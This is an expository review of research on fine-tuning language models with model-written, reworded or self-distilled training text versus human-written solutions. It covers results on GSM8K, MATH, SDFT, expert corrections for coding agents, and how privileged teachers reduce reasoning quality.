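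A model can also supply the whole answer. Mistral attempted each question five times, and the researchers kept one attempt that reached the right answer, if there was one. Training on these filtered samples gave 44.9% on GSM8K, barely better than training on human text, and 25.7% on algebra, five points better. On ECQA, though, it gave 58.6%, far below the 68.0% from human explanations, even though the samples were the text most familiar to Mistral and the human explanations had a perplexity of 51. Ren and colleagues read the samples and found that many reached the right option without sound reasoning. ECQA questions have five options, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time.

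The repaired answers from the James example, which Ren and colleagues call "minimum change" data, avoid both problems because GPT-4 edits only the attempts that are wrong. Mistral did about as well when trained on its own repaired attempts as when trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. With the repaired attempts, it scored slightly higher on algebra (31.4% against 30.2%) and HumanEval (40.9% against 36.5%), about the same on MBPP, and slightly lower on GSM8K and ECQA. Mistral wrote most of the explanations in the repaired data, so GPT-4's better explanations can't be the main reason why training on machine text works.

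Ren and colleagues also trained Mistral on Llama-2's attempts, repaired in the same way. These had a higher average perplexity under Mistral than its own repaired attempts (3.5 against 2.5), yet training on them gave better results on ECQA, MBPP and HumanEval and worse ones on GSM8K and algebra. These results suggest that a language model's ordinary wording is enough, even when that model isn't the student.

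### Correct, incorrect and paraphrased solutions

Chandra and colleagues asked whether models can learn more from familiar text than from human text even when the familiar text is wrong. Their students were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Most of the machine text came from the chat version of Gemma-2-27B, a larger relative of two of the students. It attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers built one training set from attempts with correct final answers and another from attempts with incorrect ones. The chat model also paraphrased the human solutions. The table shows the best accuracy that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B reached, in per cent.

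| Training text | 2B, MATH | 9B, MATH | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| Human solutions, paraphrased | 20 | 37 | – | 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B, correct answers | 23 | 34 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-27B, incorrect answers | 19 | 32 | 40 | 26 |

Even the incorrect machine-written solutions led to higher scores than the human ones in every column. The ranking on MATH stayed the same when Chandra and colleagues repeated the 2B runs with five random seeds. Mean scores were 16.2% for human text, 18.3% for incorrect machine text and 22.3% for correct machine text, with standard deviations below one point. They did not repeat the paraphrase runs with multiple seeds. They also report each model's best test-set score during training, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate.

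Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B's incorrect solutions and found that six had only minor problems, such as an arithmetic slip at the end. Of ten solutions with correct final answers, four contained wrong reasoning. In one, the model counted the same combinations of school courses several times and still arrived at the right total, 9. The correct and incorrect solutions therefore overlap a good deal in the quality of their reasoning.

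To see what happens when the reasoning really is bad, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions that use invented formulas throughout. One solution calculates how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade, given that 24 make 32 gallons. It multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The 2B model predicted these flawed solutions about as well as correct machine-written ones. Its loss per token at the start of training was 0.59 on the flawed solutions, 0.57 on the correct ones and 0.86 on human ones. But after training only on the flawed solutions, it solved 8% of MATH problems, down from 12% before training. When a quarter of the training set was flawed in this way, it scored 18%, about the same as after training on human solutions. When half was flawed, it scored 14%.

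Results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, show the same limit. Familiar wording makes incorrect solutions as easy to absorb as correct ones. Chandra and colleagues had no human solutions for this task, so they could compare only correct and incorrect machine text. The 2B model reached 36% when trained on correct solutions and 16% when trained on incorrect ones. The figures were 38% and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 34% and 18% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

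Paraphrasing human solutions comes closer than any other experiment in the two papers to testing wording alone, and it helped in every case the table covers. It also raised MBPP scores from 40% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 28% to 46% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yet on MATH it barely changed perplexity, which is supposed to explain the benefit. Perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, or 0.03 nats per token, while correct machine solutions started training with a loss 0.29 nats lower than human text. These two figures come from different measurements, but they suggest that paraphrasing closed roughly a tenth of the gap in predictability, while it closed half of the 2B model's gap in accuracy. Either small changes in perplexity matter a great deal, or the paraphrases helped for some other reason.

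One possible explanation is the answer format. In the pair of solutions that the paper prints, the paraphrase ends with the line the prompt asks for, "Final Answer: The final answer is …", and the human solution does not. A base model that learns to finish in this format could score higher without getting better at mathematics. The paraphrase also states the formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution uses without stating.

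Chandra and colleagues also trained the students on text they wrote themselves. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% on MATH after training on its own correct solutions, two points higher than with human solutions, even though its own covered only 1,295 problems and the human ones covered all 7,500. Llama-3.1-8B scored 23% with its own solutions and 22% with Gemma-2-27B's. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with human solutions, scoring 56%, compared with 55% with its own, 52% with Gemma-2-27B's and 53% before training. Chandra and colleagues think this model was already saturated with mathematics, so any training set could add little.

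### Wording against the rival explanations

In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) repeated the first paper's comparison a year later with newer student models, averaging each result over three random seeds. GPT-4o either solved the problems in its own way or restated the human solutions in its own words, so the effect of changing the wording can be separated from the effect of changing the solution.

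| Student and task | Human solutions | Human solutions reworded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 44.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH algebra | 19.4 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 32.5 | 30.6 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH algebra | 40.4 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MBPP | 44.5 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
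| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH algebra | 89.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

For Mistral and Llama-3, rewording recovered between a quarter and a half of the gap on the two mathematics tasks. The rest came from letting GPT-4o choose the steps as well as the words. On MBPP, rewording did not help, which conflicts with the large gains that Chandra and colleagues found there. Chandra and colleagues trained base models, while Ren, Chen and Liu used models that had already been through assistant training, so the base models may have been more sensitive to the layout of the code they copied. The whole effect nearly disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B.

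The size of the wording effect also depends on which model does the rewording. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Mistral scored 47.1% on GSM8K when trained on human solutions reworded by GPT-4, but 61.4% when Claude reworded them, which was better than the 58.6% it scored when trained on Claude's own solutions. For Llama-2, Claude's rewordings were no better than the human text. Models evidently reword differently, and one that makes few changes may leave the awkward parts of a human solution in place.

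The most popular rival explanation is that a model's own phrasings work better because they contain extra detail. The 2024 paper includes enough versions of the same algebra problems to test this, and the results for Mistral are below.

| Training text | Average tokens | Perplexity | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 163 | 5.83 | 20.6% |
| Human solutions expanded by GPT-4 in the human style | 484 | 2.62 | 22.3% |
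| GPT-4, step by step | 452 | 2.25 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, direct answers | 329 | 2.20 | 30.2% |
| Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 | 267 | 3.51 | 31.0% |
| Mistral's attempts repaired by GPT-4 | 298 | 1.85 | 31.4% |

A moderate amount of extra explanation may well be part of why the three best texts work, since all three are at least 60% longer than the human solutions. More detail doesn't always help, though, as the two longest texts did little better than the human solutions. On GSM8K, expanding the human solutions in their own style raised Mistral from 43.4% to 50.6%, and GPT-4's step-by-step solutions, which were slightly shorter than the expanded ones, gave 57.4%. Detail and style therefore seem to have added about seven points each. Programming is the clearest exception to the link between extra length and better results, because Mistral's repaired MBPP programs were shorter than the human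 ones (64 tokens against 72) and still trained it better, at 35.4% against 27.6%.

Clean formatting is harder to rule out as an explanation. The calculator annotations in GSM8K's human solutions can't explain results on other tasks, and Ren and colleagues put every training set into a common format with the final answer at the end. This fixes the most obvious problem but doesn't address stray symbols, inconsistent layout or extra solutions. One of the human algebra answers, for example, has a second solution after the first. These flaws are arguably wording too, though a developer could remove them without a language model.

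Solutions written by a more capable model do seem to help a weak student. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% after training on Gemma-2-27B's correct solutions and 19% after training on its own, although it had over four times as many of the larger model's solutions. Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit in this way, and Mistral did well when trained on its own repaired attempts. The benefit of a stronger model's solutions does not come from their greater accuracy. The version of GPT-4 used for the 2024 results solved only 82.5% of the algebra training problems, and when Ren, Chen and Liu removed its wrong answers, Mistral's score went from 30.1% to 29.3%.

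Discarding failed answers can leave a training set with easier problems, but this explains the least of the improvement. It could inflate the results of any method that filters this way, such as Mistral's rewording of GSM8K. But paraphrasing keeps every problem, and GPT-4's unfiltered answers, including their mistakes, worked better as training data than human text.

### Does perplexity predict which text trains best?

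A developer who chooses the candidate training set with the lowest perplexity, on the theory that familiarity drives the effect and perplexity measures familiarity, may not get the best one. In the algebra results above, GPT-4's step-by-step solutions and its direct answers have almost the same perplexity, but training on them gives accuracies that differ by six points. GPT-4's rewordings of human solutions have a much higher perplexity than either, and training on them gives higher accuracy than both.

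Perplexity can mislead partly because it averages over tokens. A text that restates each number and repeats each conclusion contains many tokens that are easy to predict from what came before, and these lower the average. Ren, Chen and Liu demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o for repetitive answers. On ECQA, these answers had a perplexity of 4.9 under Mistral, compared with 5.6 for GPT-4o's normal answers, although Mistral would hardly ever write that way.

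Self-aligned perplexity, an alternative to ordinary perplexity, puts one of the student's own answers to a different question in the prompt, tells the student to follow that style, then measures the perplexity of the candidate text. This gives higher perplexity to candidates that depart from the student's style. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral scored 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct ones. Claude's answers had lower ordinary perplexity (1.96 against 2.09), but the step-by-step answers had lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26 against 2.45).

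Ren, Chen and Liu used 50 examples per method to rank up to seven ways of producing answers on 16 tasks, then compared the ranking with actual results after training. On tasks where more training data made a noticeable difference, the rank correlation averaged a useful but modest 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Picking the top-ranked method gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude. The choice can matter far more on a single task. On API-Bank, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, Llama-3 scored 54.7% after training on Claude's answers and 22.7% after training on GPT-4o's step-by-step answers.

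*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) instead treats some surprise as desirable, since a student model has nothing to learn from text it would have written anyway. For every token, it records the surprisal (the negative log-probability) and the rank (the token's place in the student's list of candidates). A token with a probability of 0.1 is fairly surprising, but it may still rank first if dozens of others share the remaining 0.9. The paper's score is the average rank divided by the average surprisal, so it is low when a text is informative but its tokens stay near the top of the student's list.

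This ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with performance after training, much stronger than the correlation for self-aligned perplexity, though the two studies ranked different kinds of text. When a single model, Qwen3-14B, scored the texts for every student, the correlation fell only to 0.79. So most of what makes a text good for one student also makes it good for the others. A text's fit with the particular student adds something, but less than one might expect from the phrase "own wording".

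### Human-written reasoning traces

The studies so far used short solutions and mostly small models. Reasoning models, by contrast, write thousands of tokens before answering, in which they try approaches, check results and abandon dead ends. People rarely write such traces, and their published solutions leave out the false starts. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former maths competitors to write reasoning traces for *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*.

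The student was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and the training set had only 50 problems. After training on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, the student solved 19.3% of a set of hard competition problems. With just 20 such traces it solved 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for a specialised maths model more than twice its size. After training on the volunteers' traces it solved 5.5%, about the same as the 5.4% it solved with no training and a few of QwQ's traces in its prompt.

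Du and colleagues then revised the human traces three times. First they added headings for each phase of the work, including one that began "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. Next they added a stage in which the solver tries simple special cases. Finally they put the steps in the order of discovery, because people tend to write up a solution after finding it and put the conclusion before the evidence. The scores for these versions were 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%.

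Length, correctness and stock phrases do not explain why QwQ's traces worked better than the human ones. The human traces averaged 2,700 to 3,200 tokens, not much less than QwQ's 3,400. They were also correct, but correctness did not matter much, since QwQ traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%. Removing QwQ's ten most common stock phrases, such as "but wait", left the score at 18.7%, so the student was not just learning those phrases. Du and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent styles of several human authors were too much for a model to learn from 50 examples. Having a language model edit the human traces made them more uniform and raised the score to between 7.8% and 10.0%. That result fits their explanation and the familiarity hypothesis equally well.

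But familiarity can't be the full explanation. Du and colleagues also trained the student on text by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of the same model, whose phrasing was the closest in the study to the student's own. Prompted to think aloud and doubt itself, the chat model wrote up to 4,953 correct solutions. The student trained on them scored between 11% and 12%, well above its score with human traces but far below its score with 50 traces from QwQ. Asking the chat model to insert self-checks into finished solutions made no real difference. A model's usual phrasing conveys a method well, but only if the model writing the solutions already has that method.

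Training can harm a model when it clashes with the model's existing way of reasoning. *Weasel* (2026) studies agents that operate websites, where each training example contains a line of reasoning followed by an action, such as a click. It reports that training sometimes made the agent worse when the reasoning came from another model or from annotators. The remedy keeps the expert's action and has the agent's own model write a plausible reason for it. This again separates content from wording, with the action as the content.

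The effect of wording is harder to isolate with expert mathematical solutions. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, attribute the harm from human solutions mainly to what experts leave out. An expert writing for other people will state that an angle is acute, or that the quadratic formula gives a certain result, without showing the work. A model that imitates this learns to skip steps it needs. Mendes and colleagues collected 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in 32 attempts each, along with 669 olympiad proofs for the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, a reasoning model. They had each model expand the expert solutions into its own reasoning and fill in the missing steps. This changed both the wording and the level of detail, so their experiments can't show which mattered more.

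When a model writes these expansions with the solution in view, it sometimes forces the algebra to reach the expected result, for instance by ignoring an inconvenient part of an intermediate result. Mendes and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on the expansions taught the student the same shortcuts and eventually made its reasoning on new problems worse, even though the words were its own and the expert's solution was correct, so they had to change the training objective as well as the text.

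## Experiments that turn a demonstration into the model's own supervision

A developer can put an expert's answer into the prompt of the model being trained and have the model produce the training signal from it, which keeps the expert's content but puts it in the model's own words. In the simplest version, the model rewrites every answer once and the developer trains it on the rewrites.

### Rewriting the answers before training

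Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the chat version of Llama-2-7B rewrite demonstrations. They gave it each task with the original answer and the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response". For maths problems, a script checked whether the rewrite and the original had the same final answer. If they differed, the original went into the training set instead. This kept problems that Ren and colleagues had discarded, probably leaving themselves with an easier set. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

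| Skill | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (OpenFunctions) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Programming (MagiCoder, tested on HumanEval) | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

Rewriting made little difference to the skill being taught. The programming gap is one problem out of 164. On GSM8K, where people wrote the original answers, the gain of 2.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and it fell to 0.2 points when Yang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. Many of the GSM8K "rewrites" may have been the human originals, since Ren and colleagues found Llama-2 too poor at rewriting solutions to include in their experiment. The clearer benefit was that training on rewrites damaged the model's other abilities and its refusals of harmful requests much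 less than training on the originals did.

The rewrites are still off-policy, and they stay fixed while the model changes.

### Live attempts with a better-informed teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead use the demonstration throughout training. They call this method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). Yang and colleagues had already given that name to offline rewriting, but later work uses it for Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' method.

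The student and teacher are copies of the same network. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets the expert's demonstration as an example response and the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". In each training step, the student writes one answer. Both copies then process that answer, computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher writes nothing during training, and the student never has to reproduce the demonstration.

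For a question x, a demonstration c and a student answer y, the loss is

L = average, over the student's answers, of Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p̄(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where p is the student and p̄ the teacher. The gradient ignores how an early token changes the text that follows it. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a gradient estimate that includes this effect, and found no measurable improvement.

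Suppose the student starts the James problem with "He writes 3 pages twice a week, so 6 pages" and is about to end the sentence there, which would lead to the wrong total of 312. The teacher has the correct solution in its prompt and favours "to", as in "to each friend". With made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.25 |
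| "to" | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1.95 |
| anything else | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

Training makes the student more likely to write "to" and so to count both friends. The two copies should mostly agree a few tokens earlier, at "writes", if the teacher answers in its own words. In that case, training corrects a mistake that the student makes in practice and leaves its choice of verb unchanged.

The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. After each step, they become a weighted average of the old teacher's weights (1 − α) and the current student's (α), with α between 0.01 and 0.05. At α = 0.02, the original weights' share of the average falls to half after about 34 steps. Freezing the teacher kept training stable but gave lower accuracy, because the teacher did not improve with the student. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back into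 the target.

### The reward hidden in the teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues also interpret SDFT as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains on that reward. Their derivation starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model:

average r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_k).

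Here π_k is the current model and β sets the size of the penalty. The best new model is known to be

π*(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

which can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π_k(y)] + constant.

This cannot be used by itself because π* is unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration in its prompt, the teacher, behaves approximately like π*. The reward for an answer is then its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The constants can be dropped because they do not change which model is best. The reward splits into one term per token, shown for the James problem in the last column of the table above. Maximising this reward has the same expected gradient as minimising the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher.

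The assumption requires the teacher to approximately match the best new model in both performance and closeness to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a set of tasks that require the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and 100% as the teacher, with a demonstration. The perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration answers the question the teacher is asked, so they also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for the same model after SFT on the demonstrations.

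The derivation calls for reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. The student writes the text under either version, and the only difference is how training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at each position. The James example suggests why this matters. Forward KL pushes up the raw score of "to" by 0.60, the teacher's probability minus the student's, while reverse KL pushes it up by 0.28. If the student gave "to" a probability of only 0.001 and the full stop 0.799, the forward push would be 0.70 and the reverse push 0.008. Reverse KL therefore teaches very little about tokens to which the student gives very low probability, and new knowledge often consists of such tokens. However, the proof of equivalence to reinforcement learning applies to reverse KL, so it does not cover the algorithm that produced the best results.

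### What SDFT achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills, choosing the settings for each method separately. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Skill | Before training | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Clinical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |

They also taught the model facts it could not have known, taken from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. After SFT on questions and answers about the articles, the model answered 80% of test questions fully correctly, compared with 89% after SDFT. A model with the right article in its prompt reached 91%. The difference between SFT and SDFT was larger on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, where SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. For this task, the teacher's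 prompt included both the article and the answer. With only the article, SDFT's score fell from 89% to 75%, and with only the answer it was lower still.

Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, answered 31.2% of the clinical questions correctly before training. The demonstrations did not include the long reasoning it normally writes. SFT on them lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and cut its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% with an average of 4,180 tokens. A demonstration can evidently teach a reasoning model something useful even when training the model to copy it lowers its accuracy.

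None of these experiments directly compares SDFT with training on demonstrations written by human experts. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, and GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers about disasters. In those two experiments, the SFT baseline was trained on another language model's text, which is usually easier for a student model to learn from than a person's.

### Separating the wording from the live sampling

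SDFT changes both the training text and how it is produced. A developer could instead collect the teacher's answers once and train on them, which would cost less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested versions of this approach on tool use. In one, the student did SFT on a fixed set of answers from the demonstration-conditioned teacher. In another, it learned the teacher's full token probabilities on a fixed set of those answers.

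Both offline versions did better than SFT with the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT. Replacing the expert's text with the model's own version therefore helped, and having the student write the text during training helped further. Together, the two changes raised the score from 63.2% to 70.6%.

Both gains have other possible explanations. The teacher's prompt asks for a thinking process, so the first gain may come partly from reasoning that the demonstrations lack. The second may come partly from the teacher improving during training, which a fixed set of answers cannot do. The comparison also covers only one task. Still, it comes closer than most to holding the source of the words constant, and live sampling kept an advantage.

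### Letting an expert take over part-way

Live sampling should matter more in long tasks, where a small early departure from the expert changes everything that follows. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software by reading files, running commands and editing code over as many as 80 turns. The researchers used numerical representations of the whole history at each turn to measure how far students drifted from the expert they were trained to copy. The gap dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing.

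In an on-policy expert correction, the student starts the task and an expert model takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert sees the student's history in its prompt. In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, then the expert found it, fixed it and tested the repair. A run goes into the training set only if the repaired program passes its tests. SFT then uses only the expert's turns as targets and the student's turns as context.

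Expert corrections borrow their main idea from DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. Unlike expert corrections, DAgger collects one action at a time, so it produces no finished program to test. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, also points out the practical advantage that expert corrections need only the expert's text. On-policy distillation needs the expert's probabilities for the student's tokens, which most commercial services do not provide. However, expert corrections lose DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

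The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the student's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
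| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| As in the row above, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| As in the 40.0% row, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Lauffer and colleagues also compared training on the even mixture with training on about the same number of complete expert runs. The model trained on the mixture solved 23 more problems, or 4.6 percentage points, which is about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The evidence for a benefit is fairly good but not overwhelming. Later takeovers seemed to help slightly more, with scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% for early, middle and late ones, but the early and late scores differ by only eight problems.

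The model's own text worked badly as training data in this experiment. Training the 32B student on runs it had completed alone made it much worse, even though every run had passed the tests. The 7B student gained little or nothing from its own successful runs. Some of the successful runs contained long stretches of rereading the same files. In a corrected run, the student's turns may include the mistakes the expert had to repair, which would explain why training on those turns wiped out nearly all of the gain.

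So the student's useful contribution was the situations it got into, and the expert supplied the words that trained it well. This favours distribution mismatch over familiar wording as an explanation, at least for long tasks. The expert was a language model, but Lauffer and colleagues suggest that a person could fill the same role. A human expert would then write fewer complete demonstrations and spend the time continuing the model's unfinished attempts.

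### Weak teachers and unfamiliar material

SDFT depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 did worse with SDFT than with SFT, but the 7B version did four points better and the 14B version seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty turning a model that does not reason at length into one that does, because the teacher is the same model and retains most of its habits. The model may learn the mathematical content of a demonstration without learning an unfamiliar way of thinking. Because SDFT generates new answers throughout training, it takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long.

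Zhu, An and colleagues (October 2026) got less favourable results in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where they ran the released SDFT code on four models and four skills. They changed the loss to forward KL, following a known issue with the code. SDFT's average accuracy was below SFT's on every model, by two points on Qwen3-8B-Base and by 29 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which ended below its starting level. In a test on recent news, three models answered between 6% and 10% of questions correctly after SDFT and between 36% and 48% after SFT.

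These results conflict sharply with the 89% and 80% that Shenfeld and colleagues found for new facts. Zhu and colleagues attribute SDFT's failure to the student's attempts. When the student has no information about an event, it writes a false answer, and the teacher then has to supply token probabilities for the continuation of that answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their teacher prompts and training. The news teacher's prompt contained only a reference answer, while Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher also had an article. Zhu and colleagues trained every method for four epochs, or passes through the data, and tested the final model, while Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method's schedule and chose the version with the best validation score. Varying SDFT's learning rate on the news task helped only marginally, so at the very least the method is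 less robust than the original results suggested.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the teacher but drops the student's attempts. Both copies of the model process the expert's reference answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. For example, where the reference has "weight", the teacher may also give some probability to "mass", and the student learns to give probability to both. In the tool-use data, SFT raised the average probability of the reference token at such uncertain positions from 0.10 to 0.94, while this method raised it to 0.86.

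The method's average accuracy over the four skills was between 0.6 and 1.8 points above SFT's. The gains on tool use were larger for two of the models, at around six points over five random seeds, but that test has only 97 questions. On the news task, the method learned new facts about as well as SFT did, but only with forward KL. With reverse KL, accuracy on the news questions fell from 38% to 11%, as one would expect if the model initially gives the right tokens almost no probability. These experiments suggest that some of the harm from expert text comes from treating each of its words as the only acceptable one, and that a developer can reduce this harm without replacing the text.

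### A teacher that already knows the answer

SDFT students sometimes start an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text in the prompt. They learn the phrase from the teacher, which had a text or a demonstration to refer to. Shenfeld and colleagues suppress this by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, but it is a minor example of a general problem: the teacher's behaviour depends on information the student will not have.

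In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined how that information affects mathematical reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, varying the amount of help in the prompt. They counted how often its responses used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

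| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in its prompt | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution in its prompt, the model wrote answers that were a seventh as long and had a third as many words of doubt per thousand tokens. It didn't need to look for a method or check for mistakes. Kim and colleagues then trained the model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers, the first written without help and the second with the full solution in view. Training on the first set lowered its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the second set lowered it from 54.8% to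 20.2%, and lowered the score on MATH-500, an easier test, from 92.2% to 65.5%.

The model being trained wrote all of these training answers, and all were correct, so a model's own wording does not guarantee good supervision. Here, the quality of the supervision depends on the prompt the model was given when it wrote the answers. Mendes and colleagues saw a related failure when models expanding an expert's solution forced their algebra to reach the known result.

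The live version had the same problem. Kim and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 maths problems using SDPO, the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. The DeepSeek model's AIME score fell by about 40% in relative terms. Qwen3-8B lost 12% and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. Removing the reasoning from the solution in the teacher's prompt reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The teacher's predictions differed especially strongly from the student's at words expressing doubt, and the KL divergence at "Hmm" was up to 6.8 times the average.

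One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits that meet certain sum conditions. After self-distillation, the model correctly found that each column's digits must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8. It then counted ten possibilities for each column, failed to apply the top-row condition, and answered 1,000. A copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning checked its work repeatedly and reached the right answer, 45.

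Something else could have harmed the model and shortened its answers as a side effect. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the final answer, and added a penalty for the ten words of doubt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the loss in accuracy. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty only partly restored the words of doubt, and large losses in accuracy remained.

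SDPO makes chemistry answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues think this is because the chemistry data contains only six main types of problem, and the test problems are of the same types, so a model can learn a direct way to solve each type. When they trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO also raised the training score quickly, with answers up to eight times shorter. But performance on unfamiliar problems got worse, most of all with the smallest training sets. In Shenfeld and colleagues' Olmo experiment, the average clinical answer shrank by only 9%, which fits this account, since the demonstrations contained little reasoning for the teacher to follow.

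The two groups disagree about whether to update the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results when the teacher slowly followed the student, whereas Kim and colleagues did better with a fixed teacher. In maths, the student learned to be brief, which made the updated teacher briefer, which in turn made the student briefer still. An updated teacher passes on whatever the student has learned, so the value of updating probably depends on whether the student has become more skilled or overconfident.

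### Can better information repair the guidance?

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that in ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is a stronger model with the same prompt as the student. This teacher has to work out the answer from the question, like the student, whereas the teacher in self-distillation does not.

The theoretical objection is that the student cannot imitate choices based on information it lacks. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports an argument that the student instead learns an average of its possible teachers. If two problems look alike to the student but their solutions call for different first steps, the teacher pushes it towards a different step on each, and the student ends up dividing its probability between the two steps.

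*PAST* (2026) uses a coin-flip game to prove how bad this can get. An answer is a string of T heads or tails, and it is correct only if all T are the same. The student flips a fair coin at each position, so for T = 10 it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the student's final flip and recommends that result at every position. A teacher that followed its own recommendations would always succeed. But before each flip, the final result is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the teacher's recommendations average out to a fair coin. The student already behaves that way, so it learns nothing, although choosing heads at every position would always succeed.

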